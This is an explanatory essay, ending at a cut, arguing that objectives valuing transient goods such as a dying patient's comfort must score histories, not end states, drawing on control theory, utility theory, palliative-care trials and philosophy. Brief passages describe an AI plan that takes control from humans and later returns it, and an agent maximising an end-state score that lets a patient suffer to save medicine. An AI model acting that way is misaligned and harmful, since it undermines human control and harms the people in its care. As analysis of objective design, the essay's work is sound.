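# Valuing What Does Not Last: Why Some Objectives Must Score Histories and Not End States

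## What does it mean to value a history instead of an end state?

Some objectives give weight to experiences that pass and leave the world as it would have been without them. The standard example is a patient who will die this afternoon whatever anyone does. A nurse can sit with her, hold her hand and talk, or stay away. The ward will be the same that evening either way. Someone who thinks the nurse should go in, for the patient's own sake, therefore values something that nobody could find by inspecting the ward afterwards. An objective that counts such experiences has to score what happened along the way. Philosophers, economists, control engineers and AI researchers all distinguish this from scoring the end state, usually under different names.

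### Basic terms

A *state* is a description of the world at one moment, at a stated level of detail. "At three o'clock, the patient is awake and the nurse is at the bedside" describes a state of the ward. A physicist could describe the same moment by the position and motion of every atom. That exact physical configuration is a *microstate*, while a coarse description of what people can observe and care about is a *macrostate*. Very many microstates fit any one macrostate. The ward is the same afterwards only in its macrostate, since the nurse's voice will have moved some air. The illustration also leaves out traces that a real ward would keep, such as the nurse's memory of the afternoon.

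A *history* is the whole sequence of states, together with people's actions where those matter. "Alone at two, in company at three, dead at four, bed remade by six" is a history. Many technical works call this a "trajectory". The *end state* is the last state of a history, at whatever time the evaluation stops. If it stops at six, the end state is an empty, remade bed. If it stops at three, the end state is a patient with a nurse beside her, and it includes the comfort. Someone therefore has to choose the stopping time as part of the objective.

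A *function* assigns one output to each input. A pain scale, for example, assigns a number from 0 to 10 to a patient's condition at a given moment. A *functional* is a function whose input is a whole curve or sequence. The number of minutes the patient spent with other people this afternoon is a functional, because it depends on the whole afternoon rather than a single moment.

A history is a sequence of states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, where $s_T$ is the end state. A *utility functional* $U(s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T)$ assigns one number to the whole history. An *end-state utility* $u(s_T)$ assigns a number that depends only on the end state. A utility functional is *reducible* if there is an end-state utility such that $u(s_T) = U(s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T)$ for every possible history from a given start. "Minutes in company" is not reducible on this ward, though showing this requires a short proof and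 some conditions. The nurse's comfort is a *transient good*, meaning that people value it for itself while it lasts and its presence or absence makes no difference to the end state.

### Three forms of an objective

Control theory, the mathematics of steering a system over time, has standard names for objectives that differ in this respect. *Quantum Optimal Control Using MAGICARP* (2025) sets out the usual three. An objective of *Mayer type* depends on the end state alone:

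$$U = F(s_T)$$

An objective of *Lagrange type* adds up a value for each moment or each step. In continuous time the sum becomes an integral:

$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \qquad \text{or} \qquad U = \int_0^T r(s(t), a(t), t)\,dt$$

Here $a$ is the action and $r$ the momentary value. This is an *additive objective*. An objective of *Bolza type* contains both terms, often with a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 to balance them:

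$$U = \alpha F(s_T) + (1-\alpha)\int_0^T r(s(t), a(t), t)\,dt$$

In quantum control, the end-state term usually measures how closely the final state matches a target, and the integral covers costs such as the energy the control fields use. *Counterdiabatic, Better, Faster, Stronger* (2024) describes the Bolza form as emphasising both the target and the path to it. Engineers generally minimise a cost, which is equivalent to maximising a value if the value is the negative of the cost.

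In the ward example, suppose a remade bed at six o'clock is worth 10 and each hour in company is worth 1. The nurse stays for three hours in one history and never comes in the other, but both end with a remade bed. A Mayer objective therefore scores both histories at 10, while a Lagrange objective scores them at 3 and 0. A Bolza objective with equal weights scores them at 6.5 and 5, and the gap closes as $\alpha$, the weight on the end state, rises towards 1.

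The formulas do not specify why a moment counts. An engineer penalizes energy use because energy is scarce, whereas hours of comfort count for their own sake, yet both go into the same integral. The three forms also do not cover every utility functional. For example, "The value of the afternoon is the value of its worst hour" assigns one number to each history, but as written it is neither a sum over hours nor a score of the last hour.

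*Optimal control and numerical software* (2014) gives a theorem that the three forms are equivalent, with a method for rewriting any of them as any other. To turn an integral into a final value, the method adds a component to the state that in effect carries a running total. A state that includes such a summary of the past is called an *augmented state*. It describes more than the ward at six o'clock, so the theorem leaves open whether a score of the ward alone could replace the integral.

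### Both terms at once: a model of cancer treatment

The Bolza form suits medical planning because a patient's condition matters both during treatment and at the end of it. *A Markov decision process approach to optimizing cancer therapy using multiple modalities* (Maass and Kim, 2017) models a clinician who chooses a treatment in each of three periods. A Markov decision process is a model of step-by-step choice in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

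The clinician can give a strong treatment at most once, give a milder one repeatedly, or give no treatment (surveillance). The patient's state has a side-effect level and a tumour level, each from 0 to 10. A tumour level of 0 is remission, and a 10 on either scale is death. In the simulations, the strong treatment lowers the tumour level by one with probability 0.7 and raises the side-effect level by one with probability 0.6. For the mild treatment, these probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. Under surveillance, side effects ease with probability 0.6 and the tumour grows with probability 0.7.

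The state also includes a flag for whether the patient has already had the strong treatment, so two patients with identical readings today are in different states if only one has had it. Maass and Kim needed the flag because it determines which treatments remain safe, so even this simple model has a slightly augmented state.

With side effects at level $x$ and the tumour at level $y$ when treatment ends, the patient receives a terminal reward of

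$$\tfrac{1}{2}(100 - x^2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(100 - y^2)$$

The base case has no other reward, so its objective is of Mayer type. In separate runs, Maass and Kim added an intermediate reward after every period, either $\tfrac{1}{4}(100 - x^2)$ for low side effects or $\tfrac{1}{4}(100 - y^2)$ for a small tumour. This makes the objective a discrete version of the Bolza form.

Suppose a patient starts with side effects at 9 and a tumour at 5, and receives the mild treatment in every period. In one history, she dies of side effects after the first treatment. In another, her side effects stay at 9 for two periods and she dies after the third treatment. The tumour stays at 5 in both. In the base case, the terminal formula gives both histories 37.5, so it makes no difference whether she dies early or late. Adding the intermediate reward for low side effects gives the longer history 4.75 for each of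 the two periods she survives, which raises its score to 47, while the shorter history stays at 37.5.

To find the best treatment plan, Maass and Kim worked backwards. They first assigned every possible final state its terminal reward. Then, for each state one period earlier, they computed each treatment's expected sum of the immediate reward and the value of the next state, and kept the treatment with the highest sum. They repeated this back to the first period. With terminal rewards alone, the best plans tended to use the strong treatment only in later periods. When they added the side-effect reward, the plans used surveillance more often in all three periods and the strong treatment only in the last. The tumour reward led to more treatment and less surveillance throughout.

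The intermediate reward also puts more weight on side effects, because the reward after the last period falls on the final state and raises their share of the end-state score from a half to three fifths. But this extra weight does not explain the change in timing, which came from valuing the periods in between. When Maass and Kim ran the model with terminal rewards only and a side-effect share of two thirds, the best plan still used the strong treatment in earlier periods for some patients. They chose the probabilities for illustration instead of estimating them from clinical data, so the result concerns how objectives behave and offers no guidance on treating cancer.

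### Expected utility and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The clinician in this model chooses a treatment, which makes some histories more likely than others but doesn't determine which one occurs. The usual way to compare such gambles is by their *expected utility*, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility.

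Shakerinava and Rayanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, state the conditions for lotteries, meaning sets of outcomes with a probability attached to each:

- *Completeness:* of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity:* if L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
- *Continuity:* if M lies between L and N in the ranking, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
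- *Independence:* mixing L and M with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the order of L and M as it was.

The proof builds the utilities from choices between gambles. Suppose someone ranks the patient having company all afternoon first, one hour of company second, and no company last. The best outcome gets a utility of 1 and the worst gets 0. If this person is indifferent between an hour of company for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of company all afternoon and a 40% chance of none, the hour gets 0.6. Only the zero point and unit of the resulting scale are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

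The theorem starts from a set of "outcomes", and its four conditions don't restrict what an outcome can be. If outcomes are end states of the ward, the comforted afternoon and the lonely one count as the same outcome and receive the same number, whereas treating outcomes as histories allows them to receive different numbers. The theorem holds in both cases, so it gives no reason by itself to favour end states. Whether some further argument about rational choice does so is disputed.

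Shakerinava and Rayanbakhsh note that von Neumann and Morgenstern applied preferences to entire plays of a game. The habit of attaching utility to the final position began with games in which that position decides the result. It suits chess, tennis and freestyle swimming. In gymnastics, figure skating and diving, however, judges score the whole performance, so ending in the right place is not enough to do well.

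If each history is a separate outcome and the ward can be in one of two states in each of ten hours, there are 1,024 histories, and the theorem allows a different utility for each. The best action at five o'clock may then depend on everything that has happened since morning. To get simpler rules, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add conditions to the original four. Their *additivity* condition implies, roughly, that someone can optimise one part of a history without considering the parts already fixed. Preferences that satisfy it have a utility equal to the sum of the rewards for each step. If each reward depends only on the ward's state before and after the step, four numbers are enough to calculate the utility of all 1,024 histories.

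A stricter condition gives *path-oblivious* preferences, which are indifferent between any two histories with the same start and the same end. The utility of a history is then the value of its end state minus the value of its starting state, so for a fixed start only the end matters. On the ward, these two values are enough to score a history. Both simplifications are assumptions about what a person values, and a person can reject either while satisfying all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.

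### What "caring about outcomes" can mean

The theorem doesn't define "outcome", so writers have defined it differently, and some of their disagreements are mostly about the definition. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, an essay on how to build AI systems that people can shut down or correct, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes reserved "consequentialism" for preferences about the state of the world after a course of action ends, usually long after. He contrasted these with "preferences over trajectories", which he later changed to "any other kind of preference" because the phrase had confused readers. One reader objected that a trajectory also consists of physical consequences, so preferences over trajectories are, if anything, the purest consequentialism. Both usages are defensible, and the disagreement involves three different things.

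A person may care about one final state. In the discussion of *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes gave the example of ranking possible states of the world at midnight on January 1, 2050. Under such a ranking, anything that happens earlier matters only as a means to the state at that moment.

A person may care about several later states. For example, someone who wants humans to remain in control cares about every moment from now on. Byrnes contrasted this with wanting humans to wind up in control, which a plan could satisfy by taking power away from people and handing it back much later.

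Or a person may care about *everything that happens*, including who did what and in which order. *Utility Functions for Human/Robot Interaction* (Yun, Oren and Croitoru, 2022) shows how much this can differ from adding up the scores of states. In its example, a robot nanny is looking after a child beside a lake. A state in which the robot has just rescued the child scores 0.5, and a state with the child in the water scores −0.2. In one history, the child is in the water and the robot pulls the child out. In the other, the robot then pushes the child back in and rescues the child again. Both histories end in the same state. The first two rows below follow from those scores by arithmetic, and Yun and colleagues computed the other two.

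| Rule for scoring the history | One rescue | Rescue, push, rescue |
|---|---|---|
| End state only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sum over states | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Mean over states | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| A rule designed to register blame | 0 | −0.1 |

The sum gives a higher score to the robot that throws the child back, while the end state and the mean give both robots the same score. Only the last rule ranks the histories as most people would. A rule can therefore count every moment of a history and still leave out what matters about it.

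Whether something counts as a state or a history also depends on the time step. A commenter in the same discussion of Byrnes's essay pointed out that a school day can be a path through lessons and breaks, while someone thinking about the timetable treats each lesson as a single state. The commenter proposed speaking only of "preferences over outcomes" and judging in each case what the outcome is. That suits ordinary conversation, but it obscures the central question in the ward example, which is whether the afternoon counts as part of the outcome.

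In this report, "end-state utility" means a score of one final state, at one stated time and level of detail. An objective that counts a patient's comfort at two, three and four o'clock is not an end-state utility, even though many writers would say it is about outcomes.

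## What do people value that leaves nothing behind?

Many ordinary pleasures leave nothing behind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* contains a worked example about a cup of coffee. A man enjoys the coffee for an hour, and afterwards his life goes on as it would have without it. Suppose the goods in his life before the coffee are worth 100 and the evils −50, the hour's pleasure is worth 10, and everything later is worth 50 in goods and −10 in evils. His life with the coffee is then worth 100, and his life without it 90. The coffee benefits him by the difference:

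$$V(S,E) = IV(S,W_E) - IV(S,W_{\sim E})$$

Here $S$ is the person, $E$ the event, $W_E$ the world in which the event happens, and $W_{\sim E}$ the most similar world in which it doesn't. $IV$ is the value, for that person, of his whole life in each world. Philosophers call this account of benefit *comparativism*. It gives the coffee 10 points because it compares whole lives, while comparing only the last day of each life would give 0.

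The formula doesn't determine what belongs in the sums. To decide that, we can use the philosophical distinction between *intrinsic* goods, which are good for their own sake, and *extrinsic* goods, which are good because of their effects. Many people count pleasure as intrinsically good, while aspirin is extrinsically good because it removes pain. Transient goods are intrinsic by definition.

The four cases below involve things that people take more seriously than coffee, and each usually leaves something behind.

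| Case | What people care about | What disappears | What usually remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort for a dying patient | Relief from pain, fear and loneliness | The relief, at death | Memories of relatives and staff |
| Company for someone with severe dementia | An enjoyable hour together | The hour, and the person's memory of it | Perhaps a better mood; the visitor's memory |
| A concert that nobody records | Playing and hearing the music | The sound | Listeners' memories, the players' practice, the ticket money |
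| Pain that the sufferer later forgets | Avoiding the pain | The pain, and the memory of it | Effects on the body; what others saw |

### Comfort for a dying patient

Palliative care aims to relieve the suffering of seriously ill people. The World Health Organization's fact sheet *Palliative care* (2023) lists relief from pain and other distressing symptoms among the aims of this care, and states that it "intends neither to hasten nor postpone death". *Palliative Care Definition*, a consensus text from the International Association for Hospice and Palliative Care, contains the same clause. Practitioners therefore describe their aim mainly in terms of how patients live until they die. Both documents also include support for the family in bereavement, a benefit that outlasts the patient.

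In *Early Palliative Care for Patients with Metastatic Non–Small-Cell Lung Cancer*, Temel, Greer and colleagues (2010) tested whether such care improves patients' lives. They enrolled 151 people at a Boston hospital within eight weeks of diagnosis, when patients typically had less than a year to live. They randomly assigned 77 to meet a palliative care team within three weeks, then at least monthly until death, alongside ordinary cancer treatment. The other 74 had the ordinary treatment and saw the team only on request. The team dealt with physical symptoms and distress and helped patients decide about treatment.

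By twelve weeks, 27 patients had died, and 107 of the survivors completed questionnaires. On a quality-of-life scale from 0 to 136, the palliative group averaged 98.0 and the comparison group 91.5. Depressive symptoms affected 16% of the palliative group and 38% of the comparison group, although about the same share of each group had started antidepressants. Patients and staff knew who was in each group, which may have influenced the answers. Temel and colleagues also recommended that later studies give the comparison group a similar amount of attention, to isolate the effect of palliative care. That makes sense as a test of a medical service, but for someone who thinks the nurse should sit with the patient, attention may be a large part of what the patient gains.

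The palliative group also lived longer, with a median survival of 11.6 months compared with 8.9. But Land (2011) noted that the trial was not designed to measure survival and was too small to do so reliably. Later evidence is mixed. *Individualized approach to palliative care integration* cites the ENABLE III trial, in which 63% of patients who started palliative care early were alive after a year, compared with 48% of those who started at least three months later. But *Association Between Palliative Care and Patient and Caregiver Outcomes* (2016), which pooled 43 randomised trials with 12,731 patients, found no association between palliative care and survival. The hazard ratio was 0.90 (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.17), where 1 means no difference in the death rate.

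The same analysis did find better quality of life after one to three months. The average gain was about 11 points on a scale from 0 to 184, on which 9 points is the smallest clinically important difference. In the five trials with a low risk of bias, the gain was only about 5 points, though still statistically significant. Johnson, Rutterford and colleagues (2024), in *Benefits of specialist palliative care by identifying active ingredients of service composition*, pooled 39 trials and did not include mortality as an outcome. They estimated that from about three months, specialists had to treat 15 patients for one to have a noticeably better quality of life. They rated 14 of the trials at high risk of bias. The evidence therefore supports a moderate benefit to patients while they live, but it is much less clear whether they live longer.

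Separating comfort from survival matters because survival can show up in an end state if the evaluation stops early enough. Ten months into Temel and colleagues' trial, more than half of the palliative group were alive, but less than half of the comparison group were. Comfort is therefore most clearly a transient good when it doesn't affect survival.

*Pharmacologic Management of End-of-Life Delirium* (Hui, Cheng and Paiva, 2024) describes a trial that comes close to this. The patients had advanced cancer and delirium, a confused state that affects most people shortly before death and often makes them agitated. All were taking the antipsychotic haloperidol. When a patient became restless, staff gave another dose of haloperidol with either lorazepam, a sedative, or a placebo, without knowing which. Of the 90 patients, 58 received one of these combinations.

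Within half an hour, scores on a scale from −5 (impossible to rouse) to +4 (combative) fell by 3.6 points with lorazepam and 1.6 points without it. Relatives and nurses also judged the lorazepam patients more comfortable. Survival was 68 hours with lorazepam and 73 without, a difference that chance could easily produce. In a larger follow-up, *Proportional Sedation for Persistent Agitated Delirium in Palliative Care* (2025), 75 patients received regular doses of haloperidol, lorazepam, both or a placebo. Lorazepam again reduced agitation, haloperidol alone did no better than the placebo, and survival did not differ between the groups.

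These trials measured relief from agitation, which is narrower than comfort. A lower score can mean that the patient is asleep and so unable to enjoy anyone's company. Observers, not patients, rated the comfort. Drugs that doctors give for comfort can also fail to provide it. Hui and colleagues report an Australian trial of 247 patients in which two antipsychotics left patients with worse symptoms than a placebo did. Even so, the two lorazepam trials show that staff can change what a patient's last days are like without noticeably changing when the patient dies.

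### Company that the person will forget

A woman visits her father, who has severe dementia. They sing together for an hour and he laughs a lot. Ten minutes after she leaves, he doesn't know that anyone came. Relatives in her position sometimes ask whether there is any point in visiting. There would be none if the purpose were to give him a memory, but if the purpose is to give him a good hour, forgetting it afterward doesn't make that hour any worse. Likewise, the coffee was worth 10 whether or not the man remembered it a year later.

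The visit probably leaves some traces. The father may have a calmer evening, since some experiments suggest that a feeling can outlast the memory of its cause, and his daughter will remember the singing. Both are good reasons to visit, but the first reason she would usually give is that he enjoys it.

People who agree that the visit matters can still disagree about what makes it good. Hedonists, who hold that pleasure is the only intrinsic good, would count only the father's enjoyment. On their view, a recording of his daughter's voice would be just as good for him if it pleased him as much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a well-known kind of counterexample, in which your spouse comes to despise you but pretends to love you. You might lose no pleasure, yet this would be a grave misfortune for you. By the same reasoning, part of what is good for the father is actually being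 with someone who loves him, which also ends when his daughter goes home. A transient good can therefore be a relationship or an activity as well as a feeling.

### A concert that nobody records

A string quartet plays to forty people in a village hall, and nobody records it. The sound is gone within seconds of the last note. This case leaves more behind than the other three, because the players have had an evening's practice, the hall has the ticket money, and the listeners will remember parts of the concert for years.

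Recording the quartet's concert would leave more behind and could give other people pleasure later, but it would not improve what the forty people in the audience heard. If the quartet instead played to an empty hall and someone filed the recording where nobody would ever hear it, the recording could survive for centuries. Most people would still choose the concert with an audience and no recording, which suggests that they value recordings mainly because someone may listen to them.

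Unlike a cup of coffee, the concert also has moments that depend on one another. If the players stop eight bars before the end, the audience loses more than eight bars of sound, because the ending resolves what came before. So a good that leaves nothing behind can still need time to become complete.

### Pain that the sufferer forgets

Bad experiences that leave nothing behind are often the easiest case to judge. Suppose a surgeon can choose between an anaesthetic that prevents pain and a drug that lets the patient feel everything and then erases the memory. Either would leave the patient's body and mind in exactly the same condition by evening. Almost everyone would choose the anaesthetic and would think it monstrous to treat the options as equally good. But a score based only on the patient's condition that evening would be the same for both.

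A case from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) seems at first to suggest the opposite. Parfit imagined a painful operation that surgeons perform without anaesthetic because the patient has to cooperate, after which they give him a drug that makes him forget it. A man wakes in hospital and can't remember whether he has had the operation. The nurse knows that he either had ten hours of pain yesterday or will have one hour later today, but she has to check which. Parfit thought the man would hope he had the ten hours yesterday, even though his life would then contain more pain.

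Even if the man is right to hope for that, the case doesn't show that forgetting pain makes it harmless. His preference depends on when the pain happens. A week earlier, with both possible operations still ahead, he would choose the single hour, and so would a friend choosing for him. He would not accept nine more hours of pain even if the hospital promised to make him forget them. Parfit used the case to ask whether it is rational to care more about future pain than past pain.

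### The objection that the value lies in the traces

In practice, comforting a dying patient has lasting effects. Relatives remember whether someone was with her. Nurses who have time to sit with patients may have better morale, and a society that looks after the dying may be kinder in other ways. Someone could therefore agree that the nurse should go in but hold that the visit's whole value lies in these effects. An end-state utility could then capture that value.

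The traces that a patient's comfort leaves in other people are certainly important. In a study of agitation in delirium that Hui and colleagues cite, average distress on a scale from 0 to 4 was 3.2 for patients, 3.1 for nurses and 3.75 for family carers. The carers live on with what they saw, so calming the patient would be worthwhile for their sake alone. But comfort may also be valuable in itself. The Institute of Medicine's *Approaching Death* (1997) describes the experience and fear of unrelieved symptoms as important "in their own right".

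We can test the objection by imagining a case in which the visit leaves no traces. Suppose the patient has no living relatives or friends. The nurse is working her last shift before retirement, and an illness that night erases her memory of the day. Nobody else sees or records the visit. The ward, the staff and the wider society are then the same whether she sat with the patient or stayed in the office. If all the value lay in the traces, it would make no difference which she did. Most people think it would still be better for the patient to have company.

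The opposite test keeps the traces and removes the comfort. Suppose the patient dies alone and frightened, but the hospital tells her family that a nurse held her hand throughout. The family believes this for the rest of their lives, and the staff believe it too and feel proud of their ward. The traces are the same as after a real visit. If all the value were in the traces, the lie would be as good as the visit, which very few people would accept.

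The family would be glad to hear that someone was there, because they think it was good for her. If her comfort was worth nothing in itself, their gladness rests on a mistake, and it would be odd to base the whole value of the visit on that gladness. Traces often depend on the value of what caused them.

A defender of the objection can reply that such imagined cases are unreliable. People learned their moral reactions in a world where kindness nearly always has lasting effects, and they may react the same way when those effects are absent. A habit of comforting the dying might be worth having for its overall results, even if a particular visit achieves nothing. This reply is serious because it could explain why the visit still seems worthwhile after its traces are gone.

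But evolution and upbringing also shaped people's concern for grieving relatives and for the morale of nurses, so the same suspicion would apply to the value of the traces. The traces are also temporary, since a relative's consolation is an experience that will end when the relative dies, if not before. If that consolation is good while it lasts, then some passing experiences are good in themselves, and the objection gives no reason why the patient's should be an exception.

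Someone could consistently place no value on the patient's comfort and hold that, once the traces are gone, it makes no difference whether she had company. But the thought experiments show that this is a substantive and unusual view about the dying.

### Activities that are complete at every moment

In *Metaphysics* IX.6, Aristotle distinguished a process or movement (*kinesis*) from an activity in the strict sense (*energeia*). A process, such as building, learning or losing weight, aims at a result outside itself and is over once it reaches that result. An activity, such as seeing, thinking or living well, contains its own end. Asking what a visit achieves assumes that visiting is a process, like building a house.

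Aristotle's test uses verb tenses. Someone who is seeing a thing has already seen it, but someone who is building a house has not yet built it. In *Nicomachean Ethics* X.4, he applied the distinction to pleasure. Building a temple has different stages, such as laying the foundation and fluting the columns, and each is incomplete without the others. Seeing has no such stages, since nothing that happens later makes it more complete. Aristotle thought that pleasure was similarly whole at any moment, and he noted that speed applies to becoming pleased but not to being pleased.

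The same test works on a hospital ward. A patient who is enjoying someone's company has already enjoyed it, whereas a nurse who is changing a dressing has not yet changed it. If the patient dies at that moment, the dressing change is left unfinished, but the hour of company the patient had before then does not become a failed attempt at something.

The philosopher Kieran Setiya uses the terms *telic* and *atelic*, from the Greek *telos*, meaning "end" or "goal". In *Midlife* (2017), he calls an activity telic if it aims at a final state in which it is finished, such as walking home or writing a book. Going for a walk, spending time with friends and listening to music are atelic, because people can stop doing them but cannot complete them. The same walk may be both, since a person can walk home and enjoy the walk itself.

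Setiya developed the distinction to explain why a successful person in middle age might feel that life is empty. The goal of a telic activity is always either still to come or already in the past, and succeeding at the activity removes it from one's life. Someone who finds meaning only in projects therefore keeps using up the sources of that meaning. Setiya advises valuing the atelic side of what one already does, because the value of an atelic activity is fully available while it goes on. For example, a philosopher can value thinking about philosophy as well as finishing the paper.

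One difficulty is that many atelic activities depend on goals. A chess player who didn't try to win would hardly be playing, and thinking about a problem usually involves wanting to solve it. Setiya claims that a life needs some value that isn't used up by reaching its goals. He doesn't propose giving up projects, and people who need an operation rightly care more about the result than about the surgeon's absorption in the work.

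The distinction between telic and atelic activities also differs from the one between lasting and transient goods. Building a sandcastle is telic, but the tide removes the castle the same day. The quartet's performance is telic too, since the players aim to reach the end of the piece, though they may also be making music for its own sake. Going for a walk is atelic, but it may leave the walker with a healthier heart. Aristotle and Setiya show that an activity doesn't need a product to be complete, but whether it leaves a trace depends on what happens afterwards.

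### The argument that what does not last does not matter

Some people draw a much more general conclusion from the fact that things pass. A simple version of their argument runs as follows:

1. An action matters only if it makes a difference that lasts.
2. In the very long run, nothing that anyone does makes a difference that lasts.
3. Therefore, nothing that anyone does matters.

The second premise is plausible over a long enough period, especially if the universe eventually runs out of usable energy. In the case of a patient's comfort, it is plausible even over a single day. The dispute is mainly about the first premise.

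The Russian novelist Leo Tolstoy gave the best-known personal statement of the argument in *A Confession*, which he wrote around 1880. He was about fifty, famous, wealthy and healthy, but he could no longer see a reason to do anything, because everyone he loved would die and people would eventually forget his achievements. He asked whether his life had any meaning that his inevitable death would not destroy. He concluded that only faith could give it such a meaning, by connecting a finite life to something infinite.

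Tolstoy illustrated his situation with an old fable about a traveller who escapes a wild beast by climbing into a well. A dragon waits at the bottom. The traveller clings to a branch while two mice gnaw through it, and he licks some drops of honey he notices on its leaves. For Tolstoy, the honey was his love of his family and of writing, and he said it no longer tasted sweet to him.

This is a truthful description of despair, but it gives only limited support to the first premise. If the honey has stopped tasting sweet, the traveller has lost a transient good. To support the premise fully, the description would have to show that honey is worthless even while it tastes sweet, because the branch will break. A patient who is glad of her visitor is like a traveller who can still taste the sweetness.

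In "The Absurd" (1971), the American philosopher Thomas Nagel replied to the argument that nothing we do now matters because it won't matter in a million years. By the same reasoning, he pointed out, nothing that will be the case in a million years matters now, including the fact that our present actions won't matter then. He added that if it isn't enough for something to matter now, it is hard to see how its mattering in a million years would help. He also argued that a life that is absurd for seventy years would be no less absurd if it went on forever.

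Nagel also argued that justifications usually end within life. It is reasonable to take an aspirin for a headache, visit an exhibition by a painter one admires, or stop a child from putting a hand on a hot stove, and none of these needs a further purpose. If every reason needed another reason outside it, the chain would never end and nothing would be justified. Something must therefore be worth doing regardless of what comes later, and relieving pain is one of the best candidates.

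A defender of permanence can answer that the chain should end in something eternal, such as union with God, and that only this is worth having for itself. The view is consistent, and Nagel's first point doesn't refute it, because the defender can hold that earlier things get their value from later ones but not the reverse. But the defender still has to explain what makes the eternal state good. If each moment of it is good, it is unclear why a similar moment on earth should have no value. If no moment of it is good on its own, the value has to come from the endless whole, and the defender needs an explanation of how, which Tolstoy's question about death doesn't provide.

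Nagel still thought life was absurd, but for a different reason: people can't help taking their lives seriously, yet they can always step back and find that the things they take seriously are open to doubt. His reply removes one argument against the value of things that don't last, but it doesn't prove that they have value.

A more moderate view is that lasting is one good feature among others. Someone may reasonably prefer a cathedral to a sandcastle partly because the cathedral will still be there for other people, and may wish that a happy afternoon would go on longer. That wish depends on valuing the afternoon, because there would be no reason to want more of something worthless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nagel held that death is always an evil because continued life always makes good things accessible. If those things were worthless because they pass, losing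 them to death would not be an evil.

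## Why can no score of the final state capture these values?

An end-state utility gives one number to each end state, so two histories that finish in the same state get the same number. Someone who values a transient good needs to give two such histories different numbers when only one of them contained the good. A score of the end state can therefore replace a score of the history exactly when the history score gives the same number to all histories that finish in the same state.

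### The condition and its proof

For a given starting state, a utility functional $U$ is reducible if and only if it assigns the same value to any two possible histories that begin there and end in the same state.

To prove the "only if" part, suppose $U$ is reducible. Then some end-state utility $u$ agrees with $U$ on every possible history. Take any two possible histories, $g$ and $h$, that both end in state $x$. It follows that

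$$U(g) = u(x) = U(h)$$

To prove the "if" part, suppose that any two possible histories with the same end state have the same value. For each state $x$, let $u(x)$ be the value shared by all possible histories that end in $x$, or 0 if there are none. Then $u$ is an end-state utility that agrees with $U$ on every possible history.

A transient good violates the condition. By definition, its presence makes no difference to the end state, so a history with the good and a history without it can end in the same state. If nothing else of value differs between them, someone who values the good assigns them different utilities, so $U$ is not reducible. One such pair is enough, even if $U$ equals some end-state utility on every other history.

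The proof doesn't assume that values add up over time, that time comes in steps or that the number of histories is finite. It also holds if we ask less of $u$, for example only that it rank histories in the same order as $U$, because any end-state utility ranks the two histories as equal, while $U$ ranks one above the other.

But both histories must be possible, and they must end in the same state. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, describe a world in which two different histories never end in the same state. A walker starts at zero on the number line, and every step leads one place further from zero. Only one route leads to each place, so every utility functional is reducible. On the ward, different histories can lead to the same state, at least in the detail people usually use to describe wards. A description that included every microstate or a record of the past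 might distinguish their end states.

### Ten days with and without comfort

Suppose a patient has ten days to live. With comfort, each day is worth +1 to her. Without it, she is in distress and each day is worth −4. She dies on the tenth day in both histories, and the next morning her room is empty. Adding up the days gives

$$U(\text{comfort}) = 10 \times 1 = 10 \qquad U(\text{no comfort}) = 10 \times (-4) = -40$$

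The two histories differ by 50 points, but both end in an empty room, so an end-state utility gives them the same value. Whether the designer sets that value to 0, 100 or −1,000, the difference between the histories is still 0.

A tie leaves the agent indifferent, so it could still provide comfort. But providing comfort usually uses up resources. Suppose it takes one dose of medicine a day, and unused doses stay in the cabinet. Providing comfort then leads to an empty room with no doses left, and withholding it leads to an empty room with ten doses left. These end states differ, so an end-state utility can rank the two histories.

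If a score of the final state gives each leftover dose any positive value $v$, it wrongly ranks withholding comfort $10v$ above providing it. With $v = 0.01$, the advantage is only 0.1, but nothing in the score offsets it. An agent that maximises this score lets the patient suffer for ten days to save medicine that adds almost nothing to the score.

Leftover medicine can be valuable because it may relieve someone else. If each leftover dose is worth $v$, an objective that counts both the days and the leftover doses gives 10 for comfort and $-40 + 10v$ for withholding the medicine. Comfort is better if $v$ is less than 5. This threshold is sensible because each dose improves one of the patient's days by 5 points, from −4 to +1, so saving a dose makes sense only if it would do at least as much good later.

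The designer could instead try to encourage comfort by scoring an empty medicine cabinet higher. But the agent can also empty the cabinet by pouring the medicine down the sink. The patient then has ten bad days, and the end state is the same as if she had received every dose. The new score therefore gives the same value to a history worth 10 and one worth −40.

### Gambles over end states

People rarely know how a history will end. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and each policy makes some end states more likely than others. If $P_\pi(x)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ leads to end state $x$, the policy's expected end-state utility is

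$$\sum_x P_\pi(x)\,u(x)$$

The policy affects this sum only through the probabilities of the end states. Two policies that give the end states the same probabilities therefore get the same score, even if they lead to very different histories.

Suppose, for example, that the patient has a 30% chance of recovering with no memory of the ten days and a 70% chance of dying, and that comfort doesn't change these odds. Both policies have an expected end-state utility of $0.3\,u(\text{recovered}) + 0.7\,u(\text{dead})$. If we add the value of the ten days, comfort is again better by 50 points. The tie doesn't depend on averaging either. A cautious rule that considered only the worst 5% of end states would also score both policies the same.

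In practice, comfort may slightly change the odds of different end states. If end-state utilities range from 0 to 100 and comfort shifts one percentage point of probability from some end states to others, the expected scores can differ by at most 1 point. The case for comfort then depends entirely on that shift, and withholding comfort scores higher if the shift is towards worse end states. In the first lorazepam trial that Hui and colleagues described, for example, survival was slightly shorter with the sedative, by a margin that chance could easily explain. A score based only on who was still alive at some later hour could count that gap against the drug but could not count any comfort it gave.

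### Preferences that ignore the path

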